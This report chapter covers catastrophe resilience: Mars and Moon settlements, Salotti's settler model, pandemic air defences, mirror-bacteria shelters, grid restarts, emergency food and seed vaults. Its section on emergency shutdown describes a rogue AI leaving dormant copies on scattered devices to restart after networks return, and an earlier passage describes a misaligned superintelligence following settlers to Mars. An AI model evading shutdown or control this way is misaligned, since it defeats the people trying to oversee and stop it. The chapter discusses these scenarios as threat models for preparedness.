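In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before one on Mars. According to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026), he thinks the Moon city could take less than ten years and a Mars city more than twenty. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months and, by his figures, take six months to get there, while rockets could leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. He still wants to begin a Mars city in five to seven years, but his dates have often slipped. In May 2025 he was aiming to land an uncrewed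 ship on Mars in late 2026, and BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* (2026) lists earlier targets of 2018 for the first rockets and 2024 for the first crews.

All of this depends on Starship, a reusable rocket designed to lift 100 tonnes to orbit. SpaceX had flown 12 tests by May 2026 and expected to start delivering payloads to orbit later that year. *Moon Before Mars?* (NDTV) gives March 2027 as the target for a first uncrewed Moon landing. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that in July Musk hoped to carry up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted that this figure was outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been on the Moon.

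NASA is moving more slowly. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for Moon deliveries worth up to $10 billion, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Robots will first survey the south pole. NASA plans to install power, cargo and communication systems between 2029 and 2032, and make the base livable after that.

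SpaceX also wants to build factories on the Moon that would make AI satellites from lunar material and chips shipped from Earth. Musk described the factories to investors in August, after the launch business had lost $542 million in a quarter, according to *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026). The journalists Nishant and Saini judged that other ventures in the filing, such as asteroid mining and producing energy on the Moon and Mars, "appear nowhere near feasibility".

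### Outposts and independent settlements

An outpost needs supplies from Earth, while an independent settlement can survive and go on raising children after the supply ships stop. As described so far, NASA's base and SpaceX's factories would both be outposts.

Size alone does not make a settlement independent. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk will receive a large award of shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent Mars colony has at least one million inhabitants. A colony could meet the second condition while importing its medicines and computer chips, and its inhabitants could die if shipments from Earth stopped.

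An outpost can survive a short interruption in deliveries. Suppose each delivery to Mars brings enough for the 26 months until the next one, and the residents keep the same amount in reserve. They would last 52 months after the final delivery. The Moon is quicker to settle because the trip is short, but a base there that expected a rocket every ten days would have less reason to store years of supplies, so its residents could run out sooner. If Earth became safe again before the supplies ran out, and the residents had a ship that could land without help from the ground, they could come home and help with recovery, as the crew of a refuge submarine would.

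Independence is much harder because equipment wears out. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates that vehicles, computers and robots typically last about ten years. Settlers would have to make replacements, and the machines that produce them, from local rock, ice and gas. At the same time, they would have to regenerate their air, water and food, which no sealed habitat has yet done unaided for much more than a year. They would also need to have healthy children, and *Mars Colonization* warns that problems with human reproduction could undermine a Mars settlement.

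### Salotti's estimate of 110 settlers

Salotti worked out how many people it would take to do all this. His model compares the hours of work that survival on Mars requires with the hours that settlers have. Larger groups save labour because people can share equipment and specialize. An activity that takes a lone settler r hours per Martian year takes each member of a group of n people r / n^α hours, where α measures how much sharing helps. For air management α is 0.7, so each of 100 people spends only a twenty-fifth of the time that a lone settler would. For farming it is 0.3, because more people need more food, and each of the 100 still spends a quarter of the time. The group can survive if

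Σ rᵢ / n^αᵢ < T

The sum covers every activity i, and T is the time an average settler can work in a Martian year, which has 16,487 hours. People spend about ten hours in every 24 sleeping, eating and washing, and Salotti subtracts a quarter of the remaining time to account for children, the elderly and others who cannot work fully. That leaves about 7,200 hours.

| Kind of work | Hours for a lone settler | Hours per person in a group of 110 |
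|---|---|---|
| Air, water, farming and waste | 6,770 | 773 |
| Energy | 6,960 | 415 |
| Mining and industry | 30,122 | 1,795 |
| Building | 6,020 | 605 |
| Children, health, leisure and organization | 9,254 | 3,626 |
| Total | 59,126 | 7,214 |

A lone settler would need about eight times the hours available. With 110 people, the hours needed match the hours available, and half the time goes to children, health, leisure and organization.

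Salotti's article actually gives T as 31.25% of the year, or about 5,150 hours, which with his tables would require about 250 settlers. This looks like a mistake, because he calculates it from the share of time that people spend sleeping, eating and washing instead of the share left over. The correct figure is 43.75%. With that figure and the twelfth of the year that his text allows for leisure (his table allows less), his numbers do give 110 settlers.

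Salotti's assumptions matter more than the slip. He assumes that a base already exists when the settlers arrive, and that they live under one dome, grow crops in glass greenhouses by sunlight, and manage without computers or robots, yet make their own solar cells and spacesuits. He admits that all this would be difficult but assumes that the settlers can do it. His estimates for metalworking and chemistry could be wrong by two thirds in either direction. The minimum number of settlers would rise to about 200 if all industry took twice as much work as he assumed, and to about 1,400 if it took ten times as much, although the formula becomes less reliable for large groups.

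The model also counts hours of labour without accounting for skills. A group of 110 has the labour of about 80 full-time adults, who must include miners, chemists, glassmakers, farmers, teachers and a surgeon. If the only chemist died, the total hours would hardly change, but the settlement might no longer be able to make solar cells. Salotti lists loss of know-how among the risks and calls 110 a rough estimate. He says this number may be too few for the Moon, where nights last about 14 days and crops might need artificial light throughout.

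*Mars Colonization* cites a much larger estimate, by Impey, that long-term survival requires at least 5,000 people. Even that many probably could not support modern industry, which Salotti expects his settlers to take centuries to rebuild. Turchin and Green estimate that New Zealand's five million people could sustain only roughly mid-20th-century technology on their own. Settlers on Mars would also have to make their own air, so even a million of them might be too few to make advanced chips. Capable robots could reduce the number needed, but the settlers would then depend on the robots, their software and their spare parts.

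### The five catastrophes seen from another planet

Distance helps most against a pandemic. Suppose a pathogen spreads on Earth for eight months before anyone notices it, all ships for Mars leave on one day every 26 months, and the settlers turn away any ship once they know of the danger. Because the flight takes six months, the pathogen can land unnoticed only if the ships leave during its first two months of spread, a chance of 2 in 26, or about 8%. It would almost certainly reach a Moon settlement where rockets arrived every ten days. Either settlement would still have to survive until deliveries resumed, and turning away a ship could leave everyone aboard to die.

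Only an independent settlement could outlast a permanent failure of Earth's infrastructure. A faulty software update could still reach Mars by radio in less than half an hour. Settlers would need their own versions of critical software and the ability to run everything without a connection to Earth.

Nuclear winter would not darken the sky over Mars, but a war could destroy the launch sites and factories that supply a settlement there. Salotti gives this as one reason why supplies might stop. An independent settlement could survive if neither side attacked it.

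A gradual loss of human control could happen on Mars too. Settlers would be short of labour from the start, so they would have stronger reasons than people on Earth to hand work and decisions to machines. They might also have little say in this. Becker's *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* points out that residents of Musk's colony would depend on SpaceX even for air. A settlement could write human control into its laws, but a town on Earth could do that more easily.

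Distance would delay a misaligned superintelligence that aimed to kill everyone, but would give hardly any other protection. Machines can travel through space more easily than people because they need no food or air. SpaceX expects to start launching AI satellites as early as 2028 and wants to build more on the Moon. Under these plans, powerful AI systems would be running in space long before a settlement there could survive without Earth.

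### What Hassabis told Musk

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly made this objection to Musk in 2012, but published accounts differ. In Isaacson's account (2023), *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk told Hassabis in the canteen of his rocket factory that a Mars settlement might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, and Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. In this version Hassabis does not mention AI following anyone to Mars.

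In a New York Times account that Gizmodo quotes, Hassabis tells Musk that his plan to settle Mars would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. The best-known wording comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who told the story to the Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. In the transcript that New Savanna (2025) reproduces, Hassabis says that his AI "will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk goes quiet. Thiel introduced this as "the rough conversation", so it is probably a paraphrase. The warning about AI and Musk's silence are fairly well supported because they appear in all three accounts, but the exact words about Mars are not.

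UnHerd (2025) reports that Thiel also claimed Musk had come to believe by 2024 that the US government and "woke AI" would follow settlers to Mars. Douthat replied that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided to win some political battles first. The warning had not made Musk give up the idea by 2023, when he told Isaacson that, with AI coming, getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

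### The comparison with refuges on Earth

Critics of space settlement argue that Earth would remain a better place to live after almost any disaster. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that this would be true even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, and Becker agrees that Earth would stay more hospitable than Mars. After a large asteroid impact, survivors on Earth would have little sunlight, but they would still have breathable air, normal gravity, plenty of water and whole cities to scavenge, all of which settlers on Mars would lack even without a disaster. SpaceX's example of the impact that killed the dinosaurs is a better argument for stockpiles than for settling Mars, because many smaller animals survived it without food stores or shelters.

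Refuges on Earth also look much cheaper. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* puts the investment in Starship at $15 billion. At Turchin and Green's rough price of $2 billion each, the same money would buy seven refuge submarines, with room for 1,400 to 3,500 people in total. The comparison is a little unfair, since Starship will also launch satellites and nobody has built such a submarine. But the $15 billion covers only rocket development, not habitats, farms or factories.

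Transport may become a smaller part of the cost. A group of 150 people needs 340 tonnes of dry food for ten years. Lifting that to low orbit would cost about $920 million at $2,700 per kilogram, the figure SpaceX gives for its first Falcon 9 rocket. The cost would fall to about $63 million if Starship meets its target of cutting the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram by 99%. Carrying the food on to Mars would cost more, and the settlers would still need an industry.

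Supporters reply that only another world offers protection if the whole Earth becomes uninhabitable. This is true, but fewer dangers would do that than it may seem. A gamma-ray burst from a distant star would hit Mars as well as Earth, so settlers would depend on their shielding, and deep rock could shield people on Earth. Mars would have a clearer advantage if a lasting poison filled Earth's atmosphere, because people in an Earth refuge would have to stay sealed in until it cleared, while an independent settlement could carry on indefinitely. But if engineers could build such a settlement on Mars, they could probably build one underground on Earth for less. Mars would then be essential only against something that also destroyed sealed refuges on Earth, such as an impact large enough to melt the planet's surface.

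Suppose that 5 in every 100 catastrophes that would otherwise cause extinction would kill everyone in Earth's refuges but spare an independent settlement. Suppose also that the chance of having such a settlement in time is 20%. It would then prevent 1 in 100 of these extinctions, lowering e from 0.1 to 0.099. These numbers are invented, but the chance of having a settlement in time is certain to be low for the next few decades. By Musk's estimate, a Mars city would not be complete before 2046, so it could not help with an AI catastrophe before then. Over many centuries that chance could become high, which makes the backup argument stronger for rare natural disasters than for dangers expected this century.

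## Keeping society working through pandemics and infrastructure attacks

A refuge or a settlement on Mars would save a small group after everything else had failed. Most pandemics and cyberattacks, even very bad ones, would leave most people alive in their own towns, where their survival would depend on working hospitals, power stations and farms. Keeping these running is partly response and partly resilience. It also helps in much smaller disasters.

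### Adaptation to advanced AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Giving a hospital backup power counts as adaptation because it limits the harm from a cyberattack, whichever AI system the attackers used. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, since it changes a capability.

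Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps, through avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes them less likely to try, for instance through international agreements to prosecute them. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws first. Remedy limits the damage once the power is off, through backup supplies and drills for restarting the grid. Avoidance and defence mostly belong to prevention, and remedy to response and resilience. Bernardi and colleagues, however, use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing adaptations and checking whether they work.

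Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because controlling capabilities gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups become able to build a dangerous system, it gets harder for a government to supervise them all. Users can also sometimes remove a model's safeguards. But adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harm was common knowledge, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them.

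The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) concludes that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for handling cyber incidents are fairly mature, but there is little evidence of how well most other measures would work against harm from AI. Measuring a country's readiness is also hard. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tested a set of indicators on Australia, covering areas such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. They could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough", but they found likely gaps, such as weak stockpiling and supply chains for health emergencies.

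### Barriers against an unknown pathogen

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism potentially crucial in the coming months, which is a judgement rather than a measurement of the threat.

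A vaccine has to match a particular pathogen, and developing one takes months. Respirators and clean air work against any airborne pathogen, including a new one, but do little against pathogens that spread through food, water or insects. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, gives priority to such general defences, and in *Resilience in the age of AI* he lists protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among them.

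A disposable N95 respirator catches at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to filter, but some air leaks in around the edges. American workplace regulators therefore assume only that a well-fitted one cuts the particles the wearer inhales by 90%. They assume the same for a reusable rubber half mask, which lasts for years if the wearer changes the filters, so a stockpile needs far fewer of them. In March 2020 the US health department estimated that the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion disposable respirators it would need in a severe pandemic. Ten million power, water, food and health workers using two disposable respirators a day would get through 7.3 billion in a year. Giving each of them a reusable mask instead would cost $400 million, assuming a price of $40 per mask with spare filters.

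Masks protect only people who wear them whenever they might be exposed. *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel* (Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 2,862 workers at American clinics. In an average season, influenza infected 8.2% of those with N95 respirators and 7.2% of those with ordinary medical masks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the workers wore either kind only near patients with respiratory illness and could have caught influenza elsewhere.

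Cleaning indoor air protects even people who are not wearing masks or respirators. If an infected person gives off particles at a steady rate, the concentration of particles in the room settles at a level inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour, which is how many times clean air replaces the room's air. Tripling the air changes therefore cuts the concentration to a third. The table starts from a room that already has three air changes per hour.

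| Added measure | Extra air changes an hour | Particles remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Home-made filter box in a 200-cubic-metre classroom | 5 to 7 | 30 to 38% |
| Five ultraviolet lamps in a 32-cubic-metre test chamber | Equivalent to 184 | 1.6% |

The filter box is an ordinary fan taped to four or five furnace filters, and the materials cost under $100. Its figures are based on airflow measurements by Dal Porto, Kunz and colleagues (2022) in *Characterizing the Performance of a Do-It-Yourself (DIY) Box Fan Air Filter*. The lamps emit far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 222 nanometres. The outermost layers of skin absorb nearly all of it, so the lamps can be on while people are in the room. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) tested the lamps on airborne bacteria, at exposures within an American limit for skin, in *Far-UVC (222 nm) Efficiently Inactivates an Airborne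 Pathogen in a Room-Sized Chamber*. The lamps also produce a little ozone, so a room still needs ventilation, and they cost far more than a filter box.

Results in real buildings have been less consistent. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, 13% of susceptible pupils in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps fell ill, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials did not reproduce this result, probably because pupils also met on buses and elsewhere. In a trial in South Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found that ultraviolet units in shared areas did not significantly reduce the main measure of respiratory infection.

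Lamps that work well in a test chamber can still fail to stop an epidemic in a town. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect six others, 60% of them in buildings where lamps treat the air. If the lamps prevent 98% of those infections, each person still infects about 2.5 others, mostly elsewhere, and the epidemic keeps growing. Stopping it would mean preventing at least 83% of all infections, so towns would have to treat nearly all shared air or combine the lamps with masks and distancing.

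Early detection gives people time to put these barriers in place. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers, and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 1,000, gains ten days. That could be enough time to hand out respirators from a nearby warehouse or close an island's ports, but not to manufacture masks. AI may help with the search. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would give vetted developers and US government partners wider access to its biology model for such work.

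Some workplaces, such as grid control rooms, cannot close for a month and need stronger protection. In spring 2020 New York's grid operator housed several dozen staff at its control centres so that they would not catch Covid-19 at home. A building can add further protection by using fans to blow in filtered air and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so that air leaks out through cracks instead of in. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter lets through at most 0.03% of particles, which cuts their concentration at least 3,300-fold. But if just 1% of the incoming air gets around the filter, the reduction is only about 100-fold, so seals, doors and how people use them matter as much as the filter.

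### Shelter from mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. Nobody has made any, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues thought in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024) that the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away.

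Thirty-eight scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. Immune systems rely on the shape of molecules to recognise and break down many microbes, so they might fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed. Most of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might fail too. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and crops, and spread through soil and water permanently. These risks are theoretical, because testing a mirror bacterium would require making one.

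If mirror bacteria spread everywhere, they would be a ubiquity risk, and people would need shelter from ordinary outdoor air. Suppose each cubic metre of outdoor air held one living cell. A person breathes about 15 cubic metres a day, so in a shelter for 150 people with one HEPA filter, someone would inhale a cell every day or two. With two filters in a row, working independently, this would happen about once in 13 years. The numbers are invented, and real filters catch most bacteria better than their rating suggests. But a torn seal or a contaminated boot could let in more cells than the filters would in a century, and any cell that got in might multiply.

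Such a shelter would also have to sterilise its water, decontaminate everyone who entered and either store its food or grow it inside. Antibiotics might save some people, but nobody could treat the world's farmland. Unlike a pandemic, the danger might never pass, but the best sealed habitat so far ran for about a year. The technology is still years away, so deciding not to develop it would be far cheaper and more reliable than any shelter.

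### Manual fallback and restarting a dead grid

In December 2015 attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power to most customers within a few hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual switches and the crews knew how to use them. A company that removes the switches, or replaces the people who understand them with an AI system, gives up this fallback. Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure also required manual work, with technicians repairing many computers one by one.

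Workers must also be able to reach the equipment. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Restarting a grid after a complete blackout, known as a black start, is difficult because most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Engineers begin with a plant that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. They use it to send power along a single line to a larger station so that it can start. Then they reconnect customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand closely matched, because a large mismatch would shut everything down again. They repeat this in several areas and join the areas once their voltages and frequencies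 match.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, and operators had restored the transmission network in both countries by about four the next morning. It helped that most equipment was intact and that France and Morocco could send electricity. An attack on a whole continent might leave no neighbour able to help, and malware still in the control systems could open the breakers again. Telephone masts often have batteries for only a few hours, so crews need radios that work without the grid. If the attack destroyed large transformers, manufacturers could take two years or more to replace them.

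British rules require the system operator to be able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60% of electricity demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. A standard like this lets engineers test resilience against a specific target. Water pumps, hospitals and food shops without backup power could still fail within those five days.

### Food without sunlight or industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organization, studies how to feed people if dust or soot blocks sunlight, or if a long power outage disables industry.

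To prepare for a loss of sunlight, ALLFED researchers propose foods that need little or no light. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) modelled seaweed farms in tropical seas after a very large nuclear war. They estimated that within 9 to 14 months the farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of global human food demand. Seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat the whole harvest, but it could supply about 15% of their food, 10% of animal feed and 50% of present biofuel production, which would free other crops for people.

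In *Methane Single Cell Protein*, García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) studied protein made from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They estimated that new factories, built around the clock, could meet 7 to 11% of the world's protein needs in the first year. Most people would have to live on stored food in the meantime. These figures come from models of a rapid global construction effort, which nobody has tried at anything like that scale.

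Growing gas-fed bacteria requires working industry, so they would be useless after a lasting loss of power. Farming would also suffer without fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks of these supplies, and by 35 to 48% after the stocks ran out. Even the lower harvests might feed nearly everyone if people ate the roughly one third of grain that now goes to animals. But these figures cover only yields, and the food would still have to reach cities without the usual trucks and trade. Gruetzemacher (2026) reports in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

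### Making an emergency shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper considers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People defending themselves against such systems might shut off their own food and power. The mildest response isolates particular systems, the next level shuts down networks and computing centres, and the most drastic cuts off power and production. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will order the stronger measures only if they believe society can survive them. Preparing for a long blackout would therefore make the response more credible, as well as saving lives during the blackout.

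The reasoning fits a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that an uncontrolled AI will cause a disaster if nobody stops it, D the number of deaths in that disaster, s the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and H the deaths that the shutdown itself would cause. A leader who wanted only to minimize deaths would order the shutdown if

p · s · D > H

Suppose an AI disaster would kill a billion people and a shutdown has an even chance of preventing it. If the shutdown itself would kill ten million people, a leader trying to minimize expected deaths should order it only when the probability of disaster exceeds 2%. If stored food and backup power cut the shutdown's death toll to one million, that threshold falls to 0.2%. The leader could then act earlier, on weaker evidence and perhaps before the AI had spread.

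Acting on weaker evidence also means acting on more false alarms, and doing so might kill up to a million people each time in this example. Resilience also does not raise s. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the networks came back. Replacing the network and computing equipment would remove nearly all doubt about surviving copies, but people might have to live without the internet in the meantime. A refuge's stores would help few of them, so most would need local food stocks, cash, paper records and hospitals that could work offline.

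Gruetzemacher also wants to keep shutdown possible. Large power plants would have a physical off switch that no cyberattack could bypass, and two people would have to authenticate themselves on site before a restart. Robots would stop working unless systems under human control regularly renewed their authorization. Nobody has tested these proposals against a highly capable AI.

Gruetzemacher adds that a credible shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take control. This assumes that the AI would weigh its chances of success and hold back if they were poor. The claim about leaders is more plausible, but the paper offers no evidence of how leaders have decided in comparable crises. That claim also matters less for accidents, such as automated systems draining the power supply by competing for it, for which Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically, without a leader's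 decision.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. By December it had not said how quickly it would spend the money (Euronews, 2025). The Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, partly in jobs and community programmes (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In spring 2026 Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. That is about half a per cent of the pledge, and the programme also covers cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

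Other commitments in 2025 were much smaller. Bengio and colleagues list $10 million from the AI company Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and up to £4 million in seed grants from Britain's AI Security Institute. For comparison, they put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024.

Funding commitments grew in late 2026. OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend against cyberattacks, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The help includes AI tools, training and technical aid. In October the British government announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising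 threat concerns* lists a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for cyber defence, for a public total of £415 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million more. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), this will consist of computing credits, access to models and technical support, so it can't be used to stockpile respirators or buy a spare transformer. Neither the Foundation's four starting areas nor the British package includes emergency food.

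## Vaults for seeds, data and knowledge

Farmers need seed to replant after a failed harvest, and engineers repairing a power grid need its plans. A vault keeps spare copies of such things where a catastrophe is unlikely to destroy them. The best-known example is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island. It stores duplicate seed samples for genebanks, the collections that plant breeders and researchers draw on.

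### How the Svalbard vault keeps seeds alive

The Svalbard vault held 1,401,285 seed samples after its June 2026 deposit, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026), bringing the total to about 1.42 million. A sample contains 500 seeds on average, and the vault has room for 4.5 million samples.

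Before sending seeds, a genebank dries them in cool air at 10 to 25% relative humidity until they stop losing moisture, then seals them in airtight aluminium pouches. The vault keeps them at −18°C. Dryness and cold slow the chemical reactions that age a seed. *Long-Term Storage and Longevity of Orthodox Seeds* (Solberg, Yndgaard and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of how long seeds take to lose half their ability to germinate. The median was about 7 years at room temperature and 83 years for dried, sealed seeds at −18°C.

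Nobody at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault opens the boxes of seeds stored there. The genebank that sent a box still owns the seeds, and only it can ask for them back. The vault's *Purpose, operations and organisation* explains that the genebank also keeps seeds from the same lot at home and tests those, on the assumption that the ones in Svalbard age no faster. International standards tell genebanks to regrow a sample before germination falls below 85% of its starting level. To do this, the genebank's staff plant the old seeds, harvest new ones and send a fresh duplicate to Svalbard.

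Researchers estimate when this will be necessary with the equation

ν = Kᵢ − p/σ

Here ν is the seeds' viability after p years in storage, Kᵢ is their initial viability and σ measures how slowly they age. Viability is on a statistical scale that turns the S-shaped decline into a straight line. If 98% of the seeds germinate at first and the half-life is 83 years, germination falls to the 85% threshold after about 43 years. Replacing all 1.42 million samples that often would mean regrowing some 33,000 a year. The world's genebanks could manage this, but only while they have staff, fields and electricity.

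Seeds may also age faster than the equation predicts. *Rapid loss of seed viability in ex situ conserved wheat and barley* cites a prediction that wheat stored at −20°C would take 424 years to fall from 95% to 80% viability. But Solberg, Yndgaard and colleagues found that germination in long-term experiments was lower than such predictions, sometimes much lower. Even the 83-year median is extrapolated from little more than two decades of storage. The *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic genebank that manages the vault, describes a 100-year experiment with 14 crops that should provide better evidence. Its first results are due in 2030.

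If the cooling failed, the frozen rock would keep the seeds cold for a long time, though not at −18°C. Nordic researchers began testing similar conditions in 1986, when they put 38 lots of very dry seeds in an abandoned Svalbard coal mine that stays near −3.5°C without machinery. Solberg, Brodal and colleagues (2020), in *Seed Germination after 30 Years Storage in Permafrost*, found that median germination had dropped from 92% to 80%. Nine lots had declined enough to need regrowing. One lot of rye had fallen from 76% to 29%, while both lots of cucumber had hardly changed.

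The Svalbard Global Seed Vault cannot store some important crops. Its *FAQ* explains that drying and freezing would kill the seeds of coffee, cocoa, coconut and mango. Potatoes and bananas rarely or never produce seeds, so genebanks have to preserve them in other ways.

### Aleppo and the leaking tunnel

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its main genebank near Aleppo in Syria. According to ICARDA, the 141,000 samples there were still safe in 2015, but the civil war had left staff unable to regrow them or send them to breeders. ICARDA had sent copies of about 80% of the collection to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, and in 2015 it became the first depositor to ask for seeds back.

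ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples from the Svalbard vault in 2015, 54,354 in 2017 and the last 24,057 in 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) describes how the seeds became the basis of new genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco. From 2016 ICARDA regrew more than 30,000 samples a year, according to Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard*, and by 2019 it had sent 42,729 new ones to the vault, with no sample lost on the way.

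Ukraine has a smaller safety margin. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that the country has sent about 10% of its national collection of more than 154,300 samples to Svalbard. Ukraine has also moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country, where it opened a permanent backup centre in late 2025.

The vault needed repairs within a decade. Meltwater had repeatedly leaked into its entrance tunnel, though the seeds were not harmed. The problem drew public attention in spring 2017, after heavy rain the previous October. That May, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Water intrusion at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2017) reported that pumps were running around the clock. By 2019 builders had replaced the tunnel with a watertight concrete one, using methods from North Sea oil platforms. Svalbard Global Seed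 Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel* also describes a plan to move technical equipment into a separate building so that its heat would not warm the ground. The upgrade cost about €20 million, more than twice the €8.3 million Norway had spent on construction. After a collapse, there might have been nobody to run the pumps or pay for a new tunnel.

The vault's operators consider it much more valuable as a backup for individual collections than as preparation for a global catastrophe. ICARDA could rely on working aircraft, laboratories and farms in other countries to restore its collection. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would first have to reach Svalbard, where they would find small samples of many crop varieties rather than a supply of food. If each wheat seed yields 40 more, a sample of 500 becomes 32 million seeds after three harvests, enough to sow about eight hectares, and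 the farmers would need other food until then.

### Copying with repair

Aleppo shows how a pair of copies can outlast either one. Suppose that each copy survives for F years on average, that copies fail independently, and that replacing a lost copy takes R years. One of the two fails about 2/F times a year. The contents are lost for good only if the other also fails before the repair is finished, which has a chance of about R/F. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 2R/F², so both copies are lost on average after about

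T ≈ F²/(2R)

The approximation works when R is much smaller than F. The full result adds 1.5F, which matters when repairs are slow. For copies that last ten years on average:

| Time to replace a lost copy | Average time until both are lost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 year (about four days) | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 year | 515 years |
| 1 year | 65 years |
| Never replaced | 15 years |

R includes the time before anyone notices the loss. If an archivist could replace a disk in four days but checked it only once a year, R would be about half a year, and the pair would last little more than a century.

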